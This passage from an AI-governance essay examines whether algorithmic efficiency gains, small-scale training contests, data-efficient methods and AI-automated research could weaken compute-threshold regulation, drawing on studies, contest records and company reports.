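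A 3.5-fold gain weakens the EU threshold about as much as one year of progress at the threefold annual rate, but the three techniques took about six years to appear. This suggests that compute-independent advances erode thresholds slowly.

The Transformer is a doubtful example of the essay's claim that the largest advances need a great deal of compute to develop. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was already several times more efficient than an LSTM in runs that one modern chip could finish in seconds.

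### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers use eight H100 GPUs to train a language model as fast as possible until it predicts text with a loss of 3.28. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. At 40 per cent utilisation, the compute used fell from about 9 × 10^18 FLOP to 3 × 10^17.

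A 31-fold speed-up in 22 months is a factor of about 6.5 a year, twice the rate from the 2024 study, and it came in a very small run. But most of it was catching up with existing research, as the first 20 records mainly applied techniques that had already been published. METR classified each record with the help of an AI model and found that techniques taken directly from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ones 3-fold and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. The record time had already reached about three minutes by January 2025 and, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, stayed there until July before it began to fall again.

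Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, separated the sources of the speed-up. Better chips contribute nothing, because the hardware is fixed. Software that runs the same operations faster contributes only about 1.1-fold, so nearly all of the gain is a real reduction in FLOP. He also looked at the years before the contest. Training the largest GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched that model for $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware cut the cost about tenfold, better use of the chips a little over twofold, and using fewer operations only threefold. Of these, only the reduction in operations weakens a compute threshold.

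The speedrun implies that efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. Parker Whitfill's separate analysis gives nearly the same rate. The retraining experiments also imply this rate at 10^18 FLOP, a match that Gundlach himself calls suspiciously close. The agreement is weaker when he compares the same years. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun implies a 6.77-fold gain, so the experiments may have missed more than half of what small developers gained. The speedrun also fixes the training data. Allowing for better data and better use of it would raise the rate to about 2.2-fold a year, although that adjustment rests on sparse information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

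Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun contest, has said that some of its tricks are unlikely to help larger models. Settings tuned to save a few seconds in a two-minute run may be useless in a two-month one. But the overall gains look only slightly smaller at 1.5 billion parameters than at 124 million. The Muon optimiser, developed by a handful of people with eight chips, appeared in the third record and later improved the training of two large Chinese frontier models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

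Further small-scale gains of this kind are inexpensive to find. By July 2026 each further 1 per cent cut in training time cost very roughly $2,500 of human labour, according to METR (2026). Halving the time takes about 69 such cuts, or about $170,000 if the price held, which it probably wouldn't. By April 2026, AI agents had shared four records with people, but none involved a deep new idea. Prime Intellect, a company that set agents to work on the contest, found that they were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but depended on human records for new ideas.

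### How often companies measure

When the gains from a new method depend on scale, the measured yearly rate of progress also depends on what the method is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same modern Transformer every year, increasing only the compute. Its efficiency appears to rise 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but doesn't rise at all when compared with the previous year's Transformer. Using an old model as the baseline can therefore make growth in compute look like better algorithms.

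Tom Davidson of Forethought asks how serious this mistake is in practice. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) considers a possible feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research while the amount of hardware stays about the same. Whether the loop accelerates depends partly on how quickly algorithms have improved for a given growth in research effort. If past improvement came from ever larger training runs, the past rate overstates the progress to expect once compute stops growing, as it would under a compute cap.

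Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare each new method with a recent one. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model:

gain as companies probably measure it = 10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

To remove the effect of extra compute, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model:

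gain at constant compute = (2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5

The extra compute accounts for only part of the measured gain. Companies that repeat the comparison every few months would find a smaller difference, since compute grows less between comparisons.

Davidson's argument is sound for a company that measures this way, but he is guessing that companies do. It also doesn't support rates estimated from long records. The 2024 study covers eleven years in which the largest training runs grew enormously, so scale-dependent gains could have substantially inflated its threefold rate. The estimates for 2023 to 2025 are less vulnerable to this because they cover shorter periods, though the compute of leading models was still growing about fourfold a year. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the comparisons at constant compute. Regulators would also need them for runs well below their thresholds,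 perhaps at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, to show how much each year's new methods help developers the rules don't cover.

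## Experiments with systems that learn from little data

The retraining experiments tested improvements to ordinary language models. Other researchers are trying to build a system that learns from a small amount of experience, as people do, which is closer to the breakthrough that critics of compute limits fear. Such a system would threaten compute-based oversight only if it also needed little compute. Most data-efficient methods found so far need extra compute, because they make up for scarce data by going over it many times.

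### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train the best language model on roughly as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts that number at under 100 million. Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words and still do worse than people on many tests.

Entrants in the main track of the BabyLM competition may train on 100 million words, and those in a smaller track on 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which adds a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may use an outside model as a teacher, but any text it generates counts towards the word limit. They may not distil from the teacher's output probabilities unless the words it was trained on count too.

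In the 2024 BabyLM round, entries that used more compute tended to score higher, because groups with enough chips could train on the same words hundreds of times. Children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, so since 2025 the organisers have ranked only models that see each word about ten times. They chose not to limit compute, because FLOP are harder to count than words and they thought it unlikely that entries used more computation than a child's brain. A good score is therefore evidence of data efficiency, but not of compute efficiency.

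The scores are still modest. According to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025), the 2024 round drew 18 models in the main track and 32 in the smaller one, and GPT-BERT won both. It learns by both predicting the next word and filling in hidden ones. The model that won on language tasks in the smaller track in 2025 also learns by filling in hidden words, and changes which ones it hides as training goes on. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) reports that it scored 71.4 per cent on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, against 70.4 for the organisers' comparable baseline. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of how the world works, it scored 51.0 per cent, and guessing would score about 50.

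In 2025, no entry that learned by interacting with a teacher beat the best text-only models, and no entry that also trained on images beat the baselines. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), which describes one of the interactive entries, also reports EWoK scores near chance. The contest's overall score isn't very reliable either, since the 2025 winners got their highest total from a model whose training had gone wrong by mistake. Choshen and colleagues add that it is hard to train models of this size to learn from examples in a prompt, which large models do routinely.

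These models may be weak partly because they do so little computation. One of the organisers' baselines is GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters. Counting one token per word, training it on a billion words, repeats included, takes

6 × 1.24 × 10^8 × 10^9 ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP

or about half an hour on one H100. That is about 7 × 10^9 FLOP for each different word in the training text. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain does some 50,000 times as much for each word it hears. BabyLM's models get a child's words without anything like a child's computation, so their scores reveal little about what a system could learn by working much harder on each word.

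### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

In June 2025 *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a paper by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore laboratory Sapient, seemed to offer a more dramatic result. Their network, HRM, had only 27 million parameters, about 15,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. After training on about 1,000 puzzles, it solved 41 per cent of the public test puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a rule has changed them, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. These puzzles had been hard for large language models.

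HRM drafts an answer, scores whether the draft is good enough, and feeds it back in for another round if it isn't. Within each round, a slow module plans and a fast one fills in details, a division that Wang and colleagues modelled on the brain. They also created up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. At test time, the network solves many versions of a puzzle and takes a majority vote among the answers.

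ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden puzzles and measured how much each part of the method contributed. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, an impressive score for its size, but only 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The brain-inspired design mattered little, since an ordinary Transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM. The repeated rounds mattered much more. Allowing one round of revision added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. A network trained with up to 16 rounds did over 15 points better even when it had only one round at test time, so the extra rounds helped mainly during training.

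ARC Prize also found that HRM learned little general skill. Its training set included the worked examples, though not the answers, from the puzzles it would be tested on. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those examples alone, the model still scored 31 per cent on the public test, down from 41. HRM must also have seen a puzzle's label in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. In effect, training stores a small program for each puzzle in the network's parameters. ARC Prize suspects that the approach will not generalise.

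Four months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the idea into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), TRM revises its answer up to 16 times, updating an internal working state several times before each revision. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, beating DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and won the foundation's prize for the best paper of 2025. Third place went to CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time and uses no other data.

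| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Simpler version of TRM (2026) | Similar to TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Universal Reasoning Model, one attempt per puzzle | Twice as many network blocks as TRM | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| CompressARC | Very small | 20–34% | 4% |

The results of the last three systems still depend heavily on long training. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that its network, like TRM, trained for 100,000 passes over the data. BabyLM allows about ten. The higher scores in *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) came with a network twice as deep and twice as many passes.

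HRM's run on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, including its training, cost $148.50. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, that buys very roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. This is nearly 300 times the compute of the GPT-2 Small run, though HRM is about a fifth of the size, but only about a fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold. If the same method could teach a network to do scientific research, it would be a discovery that compute-based oversight could not handle.

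Nothing so far suggests that it could. HRM and TRM also solve Sudoku and mazes, but these too are puzzles with fixed formats and easily checked answers. Large models have since overtaken them on ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026 ARC Prize had verified scores of 98 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Gemini cost $0.52 a puzzle, compared with $1.48 for HRM, although HRM's figure includes training and Gemini's does not.

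One attempt to make small networks more flexible loses much of their data efficiency. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters meant to learn each new puzzle from the examples in front of it. The model was trained on a much larger collection of ARC-style puzzles than HRM was, and it scored 29.5 per cent on the public test. Its developers call this a record for its cost per puzzle. An outside team reproduced the score, but its members are also co-authors of the paper.

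### Fixed data and growing compute

Other researchers study how much a language model can learn from a fixed amount of text when compute is unlimited. They do so because large developers expect a shortage of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold.

The Stanford team limited its models to 200 million tokens of web text. The usual ways of using more compute soon stopped helping. A model trained for too many passes, or with too many parameters, begins to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this by strengthening weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting was about 30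 times the usual one. They then trained several copies from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

Together, five copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted text as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as much data. The extrapolated figure for infinitely many, infinitely large copies is 5.17 times. The best group of models also beat the best ordinary model by an average of 9 per cent on simple tests of science and common sense.

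The cost in compute follows from the rule for counting training operations, with two more factors:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes × copies

The table applies it to the team's settings. The last row is an estimate of what the standard method would need to match the five copies by using more text, assuming the same model size and number of passes.

| Method | Different tokens | Parameters | Passes | Copies | Compute |
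|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 million | 600 million | 4 | 1 | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Strong weight decay | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 8 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Strong weight decay, five copies | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 16 | 5 | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Standard with more text | 750 million | 600 million | 4 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP |

The five copies use 3.75 times less data than the standard method would need, but about 12 times more compute. Even if the standard method switched to the larger model for the extra text, the five copies would still use about five times more compute. A regulator counting FLOP would therefore notice the data-efficient run more easily.

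Kim and colleagues used distillation to train one small model on text written by eight copies, and kept 83 per cent of the benefit. The final model takes less compute to run, but the developer still has to train the eight copies first.

A method that reduced the number of tokens without changing the other factors would save compute in proportion. The Stanford team came closest to this when they continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. Groups of copies trained on only 4 billion distinct tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion, which the team counts as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Four copies were enough to beat it, but each went through the data at least twice, so together they processed at least 32 billion tokens. The compute saving was therefore at most about 2.3-fold.

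### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest, has explored the same trade-off since February 2026. Contestants get 100 million tokens and try to reach the lowest loss, with separate tracks for runs of 15 minutes, one hour, two hours and practically unlimited time.

Q Labs announced in March that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total had matched the performance an ordinary model would need a billion tokens to reach, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. A record set the same day took about 44 hours on 16 H100s. By late April the loss had fallen to 3.001, from 3.402 for the first baseline. The April run took 68 hours on 32 H100s, about 350 times the compute of the baseline, which took 47 minutes on eight. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation, the April run used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

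The two contests can also be used to estimate how much more compute training takes when data is limited. In March 2026, a run on the Slowrun's one-hour track reached a loss of 3.278 in 55.7 minutes. The speedrun, which lets contestants use as much text as they want, had a record of 1.43 minutes for a loss of 3.28 on the same number and type of chips. Limiting the text made training take about 39 times as much compute. The comparison is rough, because the contests may not measure loss on exactly the same text.

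The Slowrun record also used about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per unique training token, which is within a factor of about 13 of the brain's compute per word on Carlsmith's middle estimate. Yet it predicted text only about as well as an ordinary model trained on somewhat more than a billion tokens, while Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion. Children learn from more than words, but the result suggests that giving today's methods close to a brain's compute per word will not reproduce a child's learning.

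Some progress in the Slowrun saves both data and compute. In early March, reaching a loss of 3.166 took 10 hours and 35 minutes on the unlimited track. Two months later a contestant reached 3.144 in under two hours with the same 100 million tokens. That is a more than fivefold saving in compute if both runs used eight chips, although a new contest always has easy improvements. Q Labs also tested several optimisers on limited data and found that Muon, which came out of the speedrun, worked best. Cutting the data a model needs is one way to train it faster, so the two goals partly overlap.

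Looping, which the puzzle solvers rely on, helps language models much less. Slowrun contestants rerun some of a model's middle layers several times, so the same parameters do more computation on each token. In the one-hour track, two records that relied mainly on this lowered the loss from 3.295 to 3.278. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) applies similar loops to small language models and tests them on BabyLM, partly because BabyLM doesn't limit FLOP.

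Large laboratories may not have made much progress in data efficiency either. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues, much as Millidge does, that AI has improved mainly through more and better data.

If methods like those in the Slowrun worked for large models, they would mostly help companies that have more chips than text. Q Labs says the contest is meant to let models keep improving as compute grows even if data doesn't. For someone trying to train a dangerous general-purpose model in secret, text is easy to download but chips are scarce. Such methods could even strengthen the link between compute and capability that thresholds depend on.

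Dangers that depend on scarce data are an exception. If governments kept certain biological data secret, for example, a method that could learn from a few leaked examples would weaken that safeguard even if it needed a lot of compute. For a compute threshold, the warning sign would be a Slowrun result that matched today's records after minutes of training instead of days.

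## How much compute it takes to invent better algorithms

Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. If developing a good method takes a large cluster, a limit on compute will also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective, giving regulators longer to adjust. The limit will do little to slow that progress if a few chips are enough.

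### What past innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations. He chose innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, because both companies describe their methods in detail. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the operations in all the experiments the paper reported.

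He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some innovations need a large cluster but hardly any running time. ZeRO, for example, splits the contents of a model's memory across many chips. It does the same mathematics as ordinary training, so its inventors only had to show that it ran properly on a big cluster.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper | Time for one H100 to do that much | Speed of the hardware, in H100s |
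|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 12 hours | 0.3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 28 hours | 0.08 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Negligible | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 18 days | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 years | No figure |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 30 years | No figure |

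Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Among the other 27, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware's speed about 2.1-fold. Price-performance improves more slowly than either, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a compute cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. One H100 can perform that many operations in under two months. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He expects the same of US export controls, because rival states probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

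These caps are far stricter than any threshold in force. The innovation in the catalogue that took the most compute used about a twenty-sixth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a cap at that level would not have blocked any of the published experiments. That could change if compute use keeps rising. On current trends, by 2028 the median innovation that takes a non-negligible amount of compute will use about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be as fast as 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, and they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

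### How far to trust the count

Barnett's totals leave out failed and preliminary runs because papers mostly describe the experiments that worked, so he calls them a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. Researchers could have needed less than these totals, since people with fewer chips would be more careful with them. If including the missing runs made every total ten times larger, 15 of the 36 innovations would still fit under the GPT-2 cap, compared with about 20 on the published figures.

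A bigger problem is that the count gives every innovation equal weight. Thirteen of the 36 carry out mathematically equivalent operations faster or with less memory, which is valuable to developers but does little to reduce the number of operations. Twelve of these 13 fit under the GPT-2 cap, compared with only about nine of the other 23. The headline figure therefore understates how much of the progress that weakens thresholds a very strict cap would have blocked.

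Innovations also differ in how much compute they save. In the retraining experiments described earlier, most of the measured gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed the original Transformer experiments but blocked the Chinchilla ones, which used about 50 times the capped amount of compute. However, the Chinchilla finding saves very little compute in small runs, so people who obeyed such a cap would have lost little by not knowing it.

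The result for eight H100s is weaker because the catalogue has hardware figures for only 23 innovations. Of the 13 without these figures, 12 took more compute than GPT-2. A patient team could still have developed some of the 12 on eight H100s, which can perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, but multi-token prediction would have taken nearly four years.

Barnett also lists gaps in coverage that probably make innovation look less compute-intensive than it is. He counted the compute used in the paper that introduced each idea, but companies often test an idea again at much larger scale before using it in an expensive training run. He could not include innovations that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. The catalogue also leaves out post-training. Barnett suspected in 2025 that post-training experiments needed less compute, but warned that this might change as developers spent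 more on reinforcement learning.

However, the 36 innovations were developed when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Under a compute cap, researchers would have a reason to stop unpromising experiments early and look for methods that work at small scale. Those methods would also be the most useful to someone trying to train a dangerous model below the cap.

### Experiments as the bottleneck

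AI companies seem to use far more compute on experiments than published papers show. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models, and the rest into training that did not directly produce a public model. Chinese companies have similar ratios. A company would not use so much compute on experiments unless it expected them to be useful, but the split doesn't show how much progress it could make with fewer.

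*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how METR's time horizon would change if experimental compute were the only limit on algorithmic progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the long run, this gives

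growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate. The time horizon then grows in proportion to a developer's total research compute. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually fades as well.

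These conclusions assume that researchers' labour doesn't limit progress, whether people or AI systems supply it. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable, and it rules out the possibility that AI systems could speed up their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. They tested another part of the model by comparing AI models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Within each family, the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, levelling off slightly at the top. This supports the link between training compute and capability but doesn't test whether experiments are the bottleneck.

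One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests. They would reach 80 per cent seven years later than the trend suggests.

Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which staff matter. With estimates for OpenAI, it becomes

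growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth rate of compute + 0.67 × growth rate of staff)

where each growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly factor and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth now slows the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so they conclude that including staff changes little. But much of that slowdown comes from smaller training runs, which a compute limit causes directly. Algorithmic progress alone slows much less. The table applies both versions, with 0.95 for λ / β in each.

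| Yearly growth in research compute | Yearly gain in efficiency if only compute matters | Yearly gain if staff matter too |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 3.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Twofold | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| None | Fades towards zero | 1.35-fold |

Freezing compute would slow algorithmic progress a lot in either version. In the second, the fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP would take about 31 years instead of 12 or 13. Whitfill and colleagues expect hiring to slow along with compute, because the same investment pays for both, and that would make a freeze more effective. AI systems could have the opposite effect if they can do researchers' work, because the research workforce could then grow much faster than companies can hire.

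### When AI systems do the research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He calls such acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion. This would be the worst form of gradual erosion for compute-based oversight, because compute needs would fall faster each year even if governments stopped anyone from adding chips.

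His model treats AI research as a large number of tasks that all have to be done. AI systems can improve in capability, the share of those tasks they can perform, and in efficiency, how much research they do per unit of compute on the tasks they can perform. Neither is enough alone. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks almost instantly but people have to do the rest, research goes only as fast as the people do their part. If AI can do nearly every task but runs no more efficiently than before, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of AI researchers stays fixed.

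Each quantity also has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli measures this by dividing its growth by the growth in research effort. For efficiency, using logarithms of yearly factors again, this is

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

which corresponds to efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow 2.4-fold. A result above one means that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, so progress can sustain itself. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45. Tadepalli derives it from the growth of METR's time horizon and from data on how long research-like tasks take people. On his estimates, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

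He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of them. In 37 per cent only capability grew fast enough, in 7 per cent only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither did. He warns against treating 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy.

The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli combined four published estimates of the rate, ranging from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest includes only the past training gains that do not depend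 on the size of the run, and if it were right, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1. He gives it a sixth of the weight and gives half to an estimate based on the prices of open models.

Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to prevent self-sustaining progress should slow efficiency gains first. They would have to cut the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent at his central estimate, but by 60 per cent at 2.52, the top of his 95 per cent range, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

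Neither model can show whether researchers or experiments are the bottleneck, because Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and Whitfill and colleagues count only experiments. The answer depends on how easily research labour and experiment compute can replace each other. Tadepalli reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this and got opposite answers from two ways of measuring compute. When they counted all research compute, their elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute fairly easily. When they counted only experiments near the scale of frontier models, it was close to zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

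The dispute is therefore partly about how large an experiment has to be. If the most valuable methods work only in very large runs, as some of the retraining results suggest, a compute limit would hold back AI researchers too. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that laboratories found methods suited to large runs because they were planning such runs. With fixed compute, they might search for different methods.

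### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the combined benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues built. Progress sustains itself if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research inputs. It is set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The index rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. To support the next tripling of efficiency, each point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, since seven such increases nearly triple it.

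Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff productivity has actually risen by about 9 per cent for each point on the index. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, staff would be about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, because it is self-reported. Labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort rises by less than staff productivity. They conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

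This conclusion also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, below the estimate of 9. That would be weak evidence of self-sustaining progress, because research inputs have probably also started to grow faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

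Even if progress did start to sustain itself, it might soon stall. AI systems help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and some of that work offers only limited gains. If two necessary parts of training each use half the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, which ends when the remaining parts limit further progress. They think AI systems doing research may be worse at finding major breakthroughs, including methods that let models learn efficiently in new environments. But they don't rule out that systems built for narrow optimisation could find such a method by chance.

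### What companies report

The best evidence on AI-run research comes from the companies that sell the AI systems, and outsiders can't check most of it. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set research priorities and that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress below the growth in its figures.

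OpenAI published more detailed measurements in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the company estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or almost $900,000 a year per researcher, which few small groups could afford.

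These rates don't measure how quickly algorithms improve. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so a rising success rate may partly reflect better choices. A Russian press account of the November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The periods and methods differ, but a gap of about a sixth does not suggest that agents have greatly sped up progress so far. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models, though some who work on pre-training said they had developed ideas together with an agent.

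Anthropic's self-reported figures raise similar problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's claim that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic also reports a more relevant test, in which Mythos Preview's research decisions were better than people's 64 per cent of the time. The company has also rated how far AI has automated each of 378 kinds of task in its model research, but it published only totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings to estimate capability.

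Cunningham and colleagues want companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. They also suggest an easier option, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers or twice the compute. OpenAI asked 101 research staff a similar question about what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. According to a press account, the median answers were 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its compute.

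Whitfill and colleagues use a formula for staff and compute in which they assume compute has a weight of 0.33. Those two losses would reduce research output equally if the weight were about 0.59, nearly twice as high. Either loss would then cut a team's output by about a fifth, so the agents would account for roughly a fifth of that output, far less than a fourfold gain in productivity would imply. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but if these are roughly right, a compute limit would slow research more than the staff column of the earlier table implies.

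## What the compute behind released models shows

Released models are useful evidence of how little compute good methods need, because anyone can test them. Their compute figures are less reliable than their test scores, since most are outside estimates and even a published figure may omit much of the compute behind a model.

### DeepSeek's cheap training run

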